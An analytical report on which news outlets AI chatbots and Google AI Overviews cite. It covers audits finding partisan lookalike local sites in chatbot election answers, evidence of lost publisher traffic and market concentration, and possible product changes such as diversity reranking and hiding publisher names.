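A lookalike local site presents itself as a local newspaper but exists to promote a party, candidate or business. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 such sites, six on the left and six on the right, and described the results in *Politico* magazine. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan lookalike.

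| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan lookalike |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave 24 answers if they all answered the same number of questions, so chance could explain most of the differences in the table. NewsGuard chose questions that involved these sites, so the overall rate is probably higher than voters would see across all election questions.

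Only one of the 168 answers described a site it cited as partisan. In another 7.7%, the only source named in the text was a partisan site, though links to others might follow at the end. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts' warning that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The analysts measured citations and did not test whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

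Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. The progressive networks published much more often during the period, and more articles give a search system more pages to match with a question. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily reflect political bias in the chatbots.

NPR found much the same when it asked ChatGPT about competitive House races. About half of the responses, 19 in all, cited a network of sites that promote Democratic candidates, according to Bot Mutiny. Ten sites in the network, including the Kalamazoo Beacon, each promote a single candidate. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, linked the ten to a larger group of 37, which also promotes candidates for state and local offices. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites.

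In both tests, the chatbots' preference for reputable outlets, however strong, didn't keep these sites out. Neither test included ordinary search, so it's unclear whether Google would have shown voters the same sites.

### Why a false local paper gets through

NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. National newspapers had probably published little on that, and a local newspaper might have mentioned it in one paragraph of a longer article. The Beacon's stories were all about one candidate, Sean McCann, and covered his policy positions and record as a state legislator. ChatGPT put McCann first and credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan".

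The wording suggests that the site succeeded because ChatGPT compared how much detail had been published about each candidate, and someone had published a great deal about McCann for that purpose. The Beacon also presented itself as a newspaper, saying it reported on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan and labelling its pages as news articles in its source code. A search system that reads such labels could treat the site as a news outlet.

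A preference for reputable outlets can only work if the search has found one. Suppose a model chooses a genuine local report over a lookalike's nine times out of ten, but a genuine report exists for only half of the questions. The model then cites the lookalike for 10% of the questions that have a genuine report and all of those that don't, or 55% overall. Even if it always chose the genuine report when there was one, this would fall only to 50%. A model could also decline to answer or warn the reader that its only source was unfamiliar, but NewsGuard's results suggest that chatbots rarely give such warnings.

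The conditions that create this shortage are common in American local news. Hundreds of counties have no local outlet, and some of the remaining newspapers block AI crawlers or charge for access. People who run a site to promote a candidate have no reason to block crawlers or charge readers. As reliable publishers withdrew, the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average, according to Zhou and colleagues.

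Lookalike sites can also gain credibility from their names. The web address of The Alaska Independent, a site run by American Independent Media, was registered on 30 May 2026, less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. The *Juneau Independent*, which reported on the new site, had to explain that the two were unconnected. Another Alaskan site, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans. A model that classifies a site by its name, as some did in the experiments on credibility ratings, could easily mistake The Alaska Independent or The Alaska Navigator for an ordinary local newspaper.

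A filter based on reputation can therefore exclude reliable outlets or admit unreliable ones. Southern Illinois Source, the new non-profit newsroom, and the Beacon both have hardly any record, so a filter would exclude both or admit both, depending on how strict it was. To tell them apart, a system would have to check who pays for each site and whether its stories cover anything besides one politician.

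### What outlet ratings measure

According to Aral and colleagues, Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting score is based 40% on failed fact checks, 25% on the quality of sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness. The score doesn't include the outlet's size, but fact-checkers probably examine large outlets more often than small ones, so a small outlet may have no failed checks because nobody has checked it.

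This could help a careful lookalike as well as a county newspaper. Suppose that each part runs from 0 for the best to 10 for the worst. A site that publishes true but selective stories about one candidate might get 0 for failed fact checks, 2 for sourcing, and 10 for both transparency and one-sidedness. Its total would be

0.40 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.10 × 10 = 4.0

Scores from 2.0 to 4.5 count as "mostly factual". That rating would be accurate in the sense that the stories were true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the site was campaign material. They might be able to tell from the organisation's separate rating for political bias.

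Other ratings can also favour familiar outlets. The combined score that Yang and Xu and colleagues used draws on judgements by NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, professional fact-checkers and researchers. Xu and colleagues say it also includes ratings by ordinary people. People may trust an outlet less just because they have never heard of it. The score is a principal component, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in the separate ratings. It reduces the effect of one rater's odd decisions but keeps any bias that the raters share.

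Critics on the American right say the rating companies are politically biased. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" and asked four large technology companies about their use of its ratings. NewsGuard has replied that it applies the same non-political criteria to every outlet, publishes its reasons and asks outlets for comment before criticising them. Outsiders can use the published reasons to check individual ratings, but those reasons don't settle whether the criteria favour certain kinds of outlet.

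NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the September audit's results, because it sells source labels for chatbots and gains when people worry about chatbots' sources. Novaknown also points out that *Politico* did not replicate the results. NPR's test gives the results some independent support, at least for ChatGPT.

Unrated outlets are a bigger problem for the reliability studies because researchers usually leave them out. Zhou and colleagues included only sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Aral and colleagues had ratings for about a fifth of the sites in their results. Xu and colleagues had ratings for 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those on the first page.

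Yang labelled unrated outlets "unknown". They made up 28.5% of the news outlets and received 19.2% of the news citations. Highly rated outlets received 90–96% of the citations to rated outlets, which is 72–78% of all news citations. Some of the unknown outlets could be excellent local newspapers and others could be lookalikes. A study that leaves them out can find that AI systems cite reliable outlets even if those systems cite every fake new newsroom and none of the good ones.

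## How lost visits and revenue feed back into what gets cited

AI systems can cite only the reporting that outlets can afford to produce, and many outlets pay for it with money they earn from visitors. If AI answers reduce those visits, they may change what outlets publish and therefore what AI systems can cite later. Well-known outlets may be better able to survive the loss, so a small advantage today could grow.

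### Visits from ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A Google query is a single search, while a ChatGPT session is a whole conversation, with a new session starting only if the user returns to it after more than an hour. Six questions about a hospital closure can therefore count as one ChatGPT session but six Google queries. ChatGPT's rate is even lower when measured by message: in July 2025, only 1.3% of messages were followed by a visit. But many conversations are about code or cover letters and never involve a web search, so the 5.4% probably understates how often people follow links when ChatGPT does search.

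Differences between the people who use the two services don't explain the gap. Within the same household and week, ChatGPT's rate was still 29 percentage points lower than Google's. The gap in the number of outside visits is smaller, at 0.41 per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google query, perhaps because a few sessions led to many visits or because the records missed some sessions.

Publishers also lose visits when people stop using conventional search. If a household moved 20 of every 100 Google searches to ChatGPT, and each service kept its average share of searches that lead to a visit, the number leading to a visit would fall from about 31 to 26. Shi and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, they made about 39% fewer conventional searches than they otherwise would have. But households choose when to start using ChatGPT, and may do so when their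 needs are already changing.

A better test came on 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Households already using ChatGPT without an account didn't choose when they got the feature, so its effect is easier to isolate. On average, their conventional searches didn't detectably change, but those that had searched little beforehand cut their searches by about 36%. The drop seems to have been mostly in searches for online tools or products. Shi and colleagues give no separate figure for news searches.

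### Visits from Google's summaries

AI Overviews reach people who never decided to use a chatbot, and researchers can measure their effect by hiding them. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with a browser extension in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They followed 1,065 American desktop Chrome users for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned 396 of them to see Google as usual and 374 to see it without AI Overviews, with the ordinary results moved up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

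| Outcome | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search, all searches that triggered an AI Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Outside clicks per search, AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Outside clicks per search, AI Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Searches with no outside click, all that triggered an AI Overview | 72% | 54% |

AI Overviews therefore cut clicks to outside sites by 38% on the searches that triggered them. A June revision put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no AI Overview, where the extension changed nothing, so it is unlikely that the group with hidden AI Overviews simply contained people who click more anyway.

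About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview, so the loss averaged over all searches was smaller, about 16% by the click rates in the April version. People didn't search more often to make up for it. They also rated their searches no worse without AI Overviews, so publishers lost visits without a measurable benefit to users. Shi and colleagues cite a second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues (2026), whose title gives the same two results: *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience*.

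The first ordinary search result lost the most clicks. Established outlets often hold that position, but they may not have lost the largest share of their visits, since results further down had few clicks to lose. Agarwal and Sen didn't break down their findings by size of site.

They also counted clicks to all kinds of websites. News may have lost less, because AI Overviews appear on about one news search in four, according to Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse*. At that frequency, the same click rates would give an average loss of about 9%. Scrunch sells services related to AI search. In its data, the share of news searches with AI Overviews rose from roughly one in six in February to more than four in ten by June. But AI Overviews appeared most often on searches such as weather and market prices, which already sent publishers few visits.

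Wikipedia lost fewer search visits to AI Overviews than one might expect for a site that is easy to summarise. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared search visits to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French as AI Overviews spread. English articles lost 5.45% by one comparison and 4.82% by the other, though some later papers quote an earlier estimate of about 15%. Something else could have affected English readers at the same time, and a randomised experiment would rule that out.

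The links inside AI Overviews do little to replace the lost visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, a 2026 study of Americans' browsing records, found that people "very rarely" clicked on them. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, these links received about 8% of all clicks. They also found no difference in how long people stayed or how often they left immediately after clicking through from pages with AI Overviews, though Google has said these visits are higher quality.

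The losses may have eased. Among search terms that trigger AI Overviews, the share of searches without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to Semrush data in AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. Users may have become more willing to click, or Google may have started showing AI Overviews for different kinds of search.

### Small publishers lost more search traffic

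Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers, compared how search visits changed over two years at sites of different sizes. Axios reported the results in *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*.

| Publisher | Average daily page views | Change in visits from search |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000–10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000–100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

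Losses this uneven would concentrate search traffic among large publishers. If small, medium and large publishers had started with 10%, 30% and 60% of search visits, the large publishers' share would have risen to 70% and the small publishers' share would have fallen to 6%.

The figures don't show that AI caused the difference. AI Overviews spread during those two years, but Google also changed its ranking algorithm in August 2024, which could have hurt small sites more. 2024 was an unusually big year for elections, so some decline in 2025 was likely anyway. Small publishers may also cover different subjects, such as gardening or recipes, where summaries appear more often or competition is stronger. Chartbeat had no comparison group of similar small sites unaffected by AI search.

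The way Chartbeat sorted the sites by size could also widen the gap. If it used their traffic at the end of the two years, a medium-sized site that had lost most of its search visits could have been counted as small, adding its loss to that group's. Sites that had grown could have moved into a larger group. Neither Axios nor Chartbeat says when Chartbeat measured the sites' size.

Other evidence makes a link with AI plausible. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people who started using chatbots visited fewer websites, and that most of the lost visits were to smaller sites. This research covered websites in general. The paper also mentions a study in which people who started using chatbots visited a wider range of sites.

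Page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, and chatbots haven't replaced the lost traffic. According to Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of page views.

### From fewer visits to less reporting

A newspaper that loses visits can lose advertising income, cut reporting and then have fewer articles for AI systems to cite. The evidence for lost visits is strong, since it includes a randomised experiment, but the evidence gets weaker with each later step.

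Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carried display advertising, so publishers often lose revenue when readers don't click through. Shi and colleagues found that sites supported by advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, by 27.5 percentage points. Neither figure measures how much income news outlets lost.

Some companies have blamed lost search traffic for cuts. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and then cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. That period began seven months before ChatGPT launched and two years before AI Overviews did, so AI can't explain all of the decline. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". Being well known didn't protect either company's newsrooms.

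Even an equal percentage loss of visits can hurt small outlets more, because a report costs the same to produce however many people read it. Carragher argues that falling income will therefore make economies of scale more important and concentrate news markets further. If a report on the maternity ward costs $2,000 and each visit earns two cents in advertising, the report needs 100,000 visits to pay for itself. A 22% loss would cut visits to a regional newspaper's version from 120,000 to 93,600 and visits to a national newspaper's from 300,000 to 234,000, so only the national newspaper would still cover the cost.

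Nobody has yet tracked a group of outlets to see whether losing visits in the AI era leads to newsroom cuts and then to fewer citations, and local newspapers were closing long before AI search. A closure could concentrate citations but also make the remaining outlets more secure. If one of two newspapers in a county closes, the other may gain its readers and become the only local source an AI system can cite.

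AI answers can also send a site visitors who wouldn't otherwise have found it. Zhang and colleagues studied 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They used communities with sexually explicit content as a comparison group because Google doesn't let AI Overviews cite them. After AI Overviews expanded to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose 12% relative to the comparison group. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest relative gains.

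The increase in comments was more than twice as large in communities devoted to opinions and personal experience as in those devoted to facts. A summary can more easily replace a report of when a maternity ward will close than a long discussion among women who gave birth there. This suggests that local newspapers' routine factual reports are more exposed than their columns or interviews. But comments don't measure visits or income, and the extra gain for communities based on experience largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions.

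### Fame, training text and money

An outlet could also gain citations because it already has many. People who often see Reuters named in AI answers may come to trust it, search for it by name or link to its articles. Search engines could treat those links and searches as signs of quality and rank Reuters higher, which would bring it more citations. Agarwal and Sen raise the possibility that appearing in AI Overviews could improve a site's rank in ordinary results and lead to further appearances, but they don't test it.

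The closest thing to evidence over time is that Perplexity's referrals have become more concentrated. Fame could produce that pattern, but so could a change in which sources Perplexity cites or who uses it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record which outlets Perplexity cited to particular users and whether those users later visited or searched for them.

An outlet's advantage could carry over from one model to the next through training text. If a chatbot often cites Reuters and people post its answers online, a later model may learn from text in which Reuters appears even more often. Journalists could add to this by asking a chatbot for background and then naming the outlets it suggests in their articles. Earlier experiments suggest that models learn an outlet's reputation from text, but don't show how much of that text came from AI answers or AI-assisted journalism.

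This effect would be slow, because a new model's training text stops months before its release. Companies can also filter out machine-written text. Fox News' low ranking in the experiments by Khan and colleagues suggests that repetition doesn't always improve an outlet's reputation. There is some evidence for individual steps, but none that the whole loop makes news citations more concentrated.

Publishers' income could affect citations more quickly. Carragher notes that publishers are changing their search strategies to compete for AI citations, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. A publisher might rewrite headlines to match common questions, or hire specialists to test which pages chatbots cite. If that work costs $50,000 a year, it takes 0.05% of a $100 million income and 10% of a $500,000 income. If the work raises citations and citations raise income, the larger publisher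 can afford more of it the next year.

Publishers do this work, but there are no good figures on whether large ones gain more from it. Their gains could cancel out if they all make the same changes. The Kalamazoo Beacon's appearance in ChatGPT's answers suggests that small sites can also optimise cheaply enough to compete, but this works just as well for campaign sites as for local newspapers.

### How fast an advantage could grow

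A simple model shows when these loops would increase concentration. It makes an outlet's next share of citations proportional to its current share raised to a power g:

next share = (current share)^g / sum of (current share)^g over all outlets

The power g measures how strongly present citations affect future ones. If two outlets have 60% and 40% of citations and g is 1.5, the leader's next share is 0.6^1.5 / (0.6^1.5 + 0.4^1.5) = 0.465 / (0.465 + 0.253), or about 65%. Repeating the calculation gives the last column below.

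| Round | Leader's share, g = 0.5 | Leader's share, g = 1 | Leader's share, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 80% |

The leader's advantage stays the same when g is 1, shrinks when g is below 1, and grows when g is above 1. After three rounds with g at 1.5, the HHI rises from 5,200 to about 6,770, even though neither outlet's journalism has changed.

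Researchers haven't measured g for AI news systems. Older work on search engines shows that a theoretical value can be far from a measured one. Cho and Roy's model used a power of 2.25, while the traffic that Fortunato and colleagues measured corresponds to a power of 0.78. Neither figure is an estimate of g, because both relate popularity or links to visits rather than one year's citations to the next year's.

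Researchers could estimate it by putting the same questions to the same AI system every month and comparing each outlet's share of citations with its share the month before. They would have to allow for changes in what outlets published and which outlets blocked crawlers. An outlet that keeps breaking important stories will keep getting citations, even if its earlier citations don't help it. Companies also replace their models every few months, which could change g or reset the shares.

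A new outlet also can't get started in the model, because a share of zero stays at zero. Real outlets can enter by publishing something nobody else has. For example, Southern Illinois Source could get its first citation from a report on a hospital that no other newsroom covered.

### When everyone discovers the same outlet

An AI system can show each person more outlets and still concentrate attention across the population. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) studied a similar effect of product recommendations on sales. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, each person can discover more while people's choices converge on the same things.

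If ten readers in ten counties each read only their local newspaper, every reader's own HHI is 10,000, but the HHI across all ten newspapers is 1,000. Suppose a chatbot then leads all of them to divide their visits equally between their local newspaper and the same national one. Each reader's HHI falls to 5,000. The national newspaper now has half of all visits and each local newspaper has 5%, so the overall HHI rises to 2,500 + 10 × 25 = 2,750. Although each reader has more variety, the market has gone from the equivalent of ten equal outlets to fewer than four.

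If the chatbot had introduced each reader to a different county's newspaper, individual readers would have seen more variety without the market becoming more concentrated. Shi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google and found that ChatGPT's referrals were more spread out overall, but not within households.

An experiment at the *Washington Post* gives further evidence that AI search can diversify attention instead of concentrating it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. All of them saw ordinary search results, and 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the results, with citations to up to five articles. The AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and also increased the overlap in what they read.

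Those two effects can occur together. If one reader opens only article A and another opens only article B, they have no reading in common and the HHI is 5,000. If both open A, B and C, they have all their reading in common and the HHI falls to 3,333. Every article in the experiment came from the *Washington Post*, so it couldn't show whether AI answers move readers from small outlets to large ones. The proportion of readers who got AI answers also varied from day to day, but adjusting for this and for readers' earlier behaviour changed the results little.

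### If AI Overviews handled every search

Carragher uses citation data to estimate how much AI Overviews could change a whole market. The estimate assumes that all visits from ordinary search pass through AI Overviews and that outlets receive them in proportion to their citations. With outlets grouped by owner, concentration in the United States, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), would rise by 33.3%, which would take a market with an HHI of 600 to 800. The Paramount–Warner Bros. Discovery merger raises the same measure by 9.9%. Across 67 countries, the median rise under AI Overviews would be 26.3%, though concentration would increase in only 49 of them.

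The merger figure comes mostly from adding together the traffic of outlets that now have the same owner, while the AI figure depends on readers changing where they go. Carragher says the data can't yet show whether visits will follow citations, and there are reasons to doubt that they would follow closely.

So far, people mostly don't click the citations. If links in AI Overviews supply only about 8% of clicks, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the ordinary results still determine where most search visits go. AI Overviews also don't appear on every search. The scenario is closer to an upper limit on their reach than to a forecast, although wider use of AI Mode would make it more likely.

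The scenario also redistributes search visits without reducing their number. Suppose three newspapers have 50%, 30% and 20% of all visits and 70%, 20% and 10% of AI citations, and each gets 40% of its visits from search.

| Scenario | Shares of visits | HHI | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50%, 30%, 20% | 3,800 | – |
| Search visits follow citations | 58%, 26%, 16% | 4,296 | +13% |
| Search visits follow citations and fall by 40% | 56%, 27%, 17% | 4,135 | +9% |

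Concentration rises less when search visits fall, because the newspapers' other visits keep their old pattern and make up more of the total. Yet all three newspapers are worse off than today, with the largest losing 6% of its visits and the smallest 28%. A regulator who looked only at the HHI would think the last case better than the one before it.

Evidence from chatbots is mixed on whether visits follow citations. The higher concentration of chatbot visits in Zhou and colleagues' data fits Carragher's prediction, but Perplexity doesn't fit it, because its citations are widely spread while its visits are concentrated. A proper test would track one system's citations and visits for the same outlets over time. Carragher's 33.3% is best treated as a hypothesis for that test.

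### What could break the loops

Visits that don't depend on search or AI answers weaken most of these effects. Total weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by about 6% between 2024 and 2025, from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion, while search visits fell much more. Axios reports that direct visits and visits from email, apps and messages offset some of the loss.

Some of that apparent growth comes from dividing by a smaller total. Chartbeat reports that the share of page views from people clicking between pages on a news site rose from about 38% to 41%, but when applied to the weekly totals, both shares come to about 2.9 billion page views. Visits with no recorded source, which often come from email, apps and private messages, rose from about 7% to 10%, or from roughly 530 million to 720 million a week, which looks like real growth. These figures are rough because the shares and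 the totals don't cover exactly the same sites or months.

A newsletter can give a small outlet an audience that no ranking system controls. If 3,000 people pay a county newspaper $5 a month, it earns $180,000 a year whether or not ChatGPT cites it. At two cents a visit, it would need nine million visits to earn as much from advertising. A subscriber also has reason to value a report on the local hospital that few people outside the county would open.

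But an outlet has to find its subscribers first, and many of them start as occasional visitors. Agarwal and Sen point out that publishers use visits to build relationships with readers and turn some into subscribers. A newspaper could therefore keep its income for several years after its search traffic fell, then run short of new subscribers. Axios suggests that large publishers are better protected because they have well-known names and stronger direct products. A direct audience can free an outlet from the loops without making the market less concentrated. In Britain in 2017, direct visits to news sites were already more concentrated than visits through search.

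Demand for fresh reporting can bring citations to outlets that had few before. An AI system can't have learned this morning's news in training, so it has to find an article by someone who reported it. The model of reinforcement can include this by reserving a fixed share of all citations for new stories and splitting that share equally between the two outlets. The remaining citations still follow the formula with g at 1.5.

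| Citations set aside for new stories | Leader's share at start | After one round | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 62% | 64% | 66% | 84% |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 58% | 57% | 50% |

When the two outlets are nearly equal, each round multiplies the gap between them by g times the share of citations not set aside for new stories on equal terms. If g is 1.5 and one-third of citations are set aside, the multiplier is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the gap stays the same. If more than one-third are set aside, the gap closes, even though past citations still help the leader.

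Some outlets break more stories than others, but AI systems don't always credit the outlet that broke the story. If a chatbot cites a national newspaper's version of a county newspaper's scoop, the citation adds to the national newspaper's existing lead. Visits from AI platforms may not reward new reporting much either. Chartbeat found that news sites averaged 4.8 page views per article from these platforms, less than half the average for home and garden sites, and concluded that chatbots favour practical articles that stay useful for a long time. A county newspaper might get more visits from ChatGPT for a permanent guide to the region's maternity services than for a report that one of them is closing.

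## What AI companies can change in their products

Publishers may not gain much in AI answers by rewording their pages. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked four models to rank sets of five product pages from the Italian market. When the researchers put an invented brand on one page and kept the facts the same, the page ranked lower. Rewriting the text in styles meant to appeal to AI systems made almost no difference. The study tested brands of products such as insurance and clothing, though the researchers say the method could be applied to news outlets. If outlets' names have a similar effect, most of the remedy depends on the AI companies, which control each step between the question and the finished answer.

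### Searching local outlets first

A model can favour familiar names before it retrieves any pages. In some of the searches that Monaco and colleagues recorded, GPT-5.5 included popular brands in its first query. For example, a query about a hospital closure that included "BBC" would mostly return BBC pages.

For a question about a particular place, a system could instead search a list of local news outlets first, then the wider web for whatever they don't cover. Google News made a milder change in 2010 by adding links to local stories, and slightly more households visited local outlets. Someone would have to update the list as newspapers close and start-ups open, and keep lookalike sites off it. In counties without a local outlet, the extra search would only slow the answer down.

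### Limiting repeats from one outlet

Search engines have long had ways to avoid showing the same thing twice. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed "maximal marginal relevance", which rewards a document for matching the query and marks it down for repeating what the system has already picked. Their method compares texts, but a simple version can compare outlets:

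score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × number of articles already picked from the same outlet

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value penalises repeats more heavily. Suppose λ is 0.8 and an answer about the maternity ward has room for three of four candidate links. The system picks the candidate with the highest score in each column.

| Candidate | Relevance | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
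|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper's report | 0.90 | 0.72 (picked) | – | – |
| National newspaper's analysis | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| County newspaper's report | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 (picked) | – |
| Hospital's announcement | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 (picked) |

Ranking by relevance alone would have put the two national articles first and second and the county newspaper third. The formula moves the county newspaper up to second and puts the hospital third. This lowers average relevance from 0.85 to 0.80. With λ at 0.95, the county newspaper would still come second, though narrowly, and the national analysis would replace the hospital in third place.

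Comparing texts to find duplicates could hurt a county newspaper. If a national newspaper has rewritten the county paper's scoop and ranks first, the original will look like the duplicate.

The outlet version has gaps too. A second national newspaper wouldn't count as a repeat, and neither would CNN after CBS News unless the system tracked owners. The count also restarts with each question, so the same national newspaper could still get a link in the answer for every county.

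### Sharing exposure across answers

A system can spread links more widely over many answers by varying its ranking from one request to the next. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) tested this by drawing items partly at random. An item's chance of being drawn next is proportional to exp(s^α), where s is its relevance score on a scale from 1 to 2, and a higher α makes the draw less random. If two articles score 2.0 and 1.8, the higher-scoring one ranks above the other 55% of the time when α is 1, 68% when it is 2, and 99.6% when it is 4. When α is low, two almost equally relevant articles therefore get almost equal exposure over time.

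Kim and Diaz combined three search methods with four language models and compared randomized rankings with a fixed one. In a task where the models drew on news articles, 11 of the 12 systems did as well with moderate randomness as with the fixed ranking, or slightly better, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. With nearly full randomness, all 12 did worse, and their scores fell by 0.05 to 0.15 from baselines between 0.22 and 0.45.

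The models were small and are now old. About 31% of the articles in the collection were useful, so even a random pick often helped. A question about one maternity ward might have only half a dozen useful pages on the whole web, so quality would suffer much sooner unless the system drew only from its best results. The method is also fair to articles rather than outlets, so a national newspaper with ten relevant articles gets ten times as many chances as a county newspaper with one.

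Retrieving sources more evenly doesn't guarantee that a model will cite them more evenly. Kim and Diaz found that more even retrieval usually led models to use sources more evenly, but also to use fewer of the items they received. *Towards FairRAG* (2026), which studied demographic groups rather than publishers, found a closer match between the balance of the retrieved documents and the balance of the answers. The match might be weaker for a model that strongly favors certain outlets.

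### Finding the newsroom that reported a story first

Google has begun to label original reporting more widely. In May 2026, it announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that more links on its results page would carry a "Highly Cited" badge, for articles that many other stories have cited. Google also indicates when an article explicitly refers to one of these sources. Its example is an article about a school board meeting, so a local story can qualify.

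A local story earns a badge only if other newsrooms follow it up and credit it. A county newspaper's scoop gets no badge if a national newspaper rewrites it without mentioning the source. The announcement includes no figures on how many badges go to local outlets.

An AI system could try to find the outlet that first reported a story by grouping the articles on an event, searching them for phrases such as "first reported by", and comparing their publication times and the people they interviewed. This would require fetching and comparing more pages for each answer. The earliest article may also be wrong or lack detail, so it would often be best to cite both the original and a fuller later version. The system could also credit a newspaper whose pages it can't fetch, as long as another outlet names that newspaper as the source.

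### Keeping a place for new outlets

Rules that depend on an outlet's record do little to help new outlets. To give unknown pages a trial, Pandey and colleagues suggested leaving the top result unchanged and filling each lower place, with a fixed probability, from a randomly ordered pool of pages that nobody has visited yet. If AI answers had six links and the probability were 10%, about 41% of answers would include at least one page from the pool.

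The researchers tried a simpler form on a website of several thousand jokes and quotations, with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw the items strictly in order of popularity, while the other saw new items just below 20th place. The share of votes that rated an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group, because good new jokes got a chance to rise.

Users can't tell from an AI answer whether a new site's report is accurate, and few click through to read it. In Yang's data from AI Search Arena, the quality of the cited outlets had no detectable effect on users' votes. An AI company that tested new outlets by showing them to users and measuring their reactions would therefore learn little unless it also paid people to check the articles.

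A random pool also favors whoever opens the most sites. Southern Illinois Source has one site, while the network NPR found had ten, each promoting a single candidate. In a pool of those 11 sites, the network would get 91% of the trial places. Allowing one entry per owner would help, but NPR couldn't find out who ran the ten sites. A company could refuse entry to sites that don't disclose their owners and funding, which would shut out a few honest blogs and probably most of the lookalikes.

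### Choosing between articles without relying on the name

After the search step, the simplest change is to hide the publisher of each result from the model. When Song and colleagues added hidden names and web addresses back to search results, the preference scores of preferred sites rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points and those of avoided sites fell by 5.9, so hiding this information narrows the gap by nearly 12 points. The system can restore the names in its citations.

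If a model can't see outlets' names, it can't discount propaganda sites, so a company could remove known bad sites first and hide the names of the rest. Hiding names would also take away the advantage a site gets from imitating a famous one. Khan and colleagues point out this risk because models tend to treat similar-looking names and addresses alike.

Song and colleagues tried three changes that left the name visible, including adding a missing price. Each figure below shows how often a model chose the preferred retailer's product over an equally suitable one from a retailer it avoided.

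| Model | No change | Same price added to both products | Told that the web address has no relation to price | Told that the avoided retailer is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

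For news, the equivalent of adding the price would be to give the model the whole article, including whom the reporter interviewed, instead of a two-line excerpt. That takes more time and computing, and it doesn't work if a paywall hides the text.

Telling the models that the address was irrelevant to price had almost no effect. Telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap worked on all five, but the researchers had to know which retailer each model avoided, and the claim could work even if it was false. An AI company would be taking a serious risk if it told its chatbot that an unknown news site usually checks its facts.

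Khan and colleagues tried a similar instruction on news. It had little effect overall and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. But they could easily steer models choosing between Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price.

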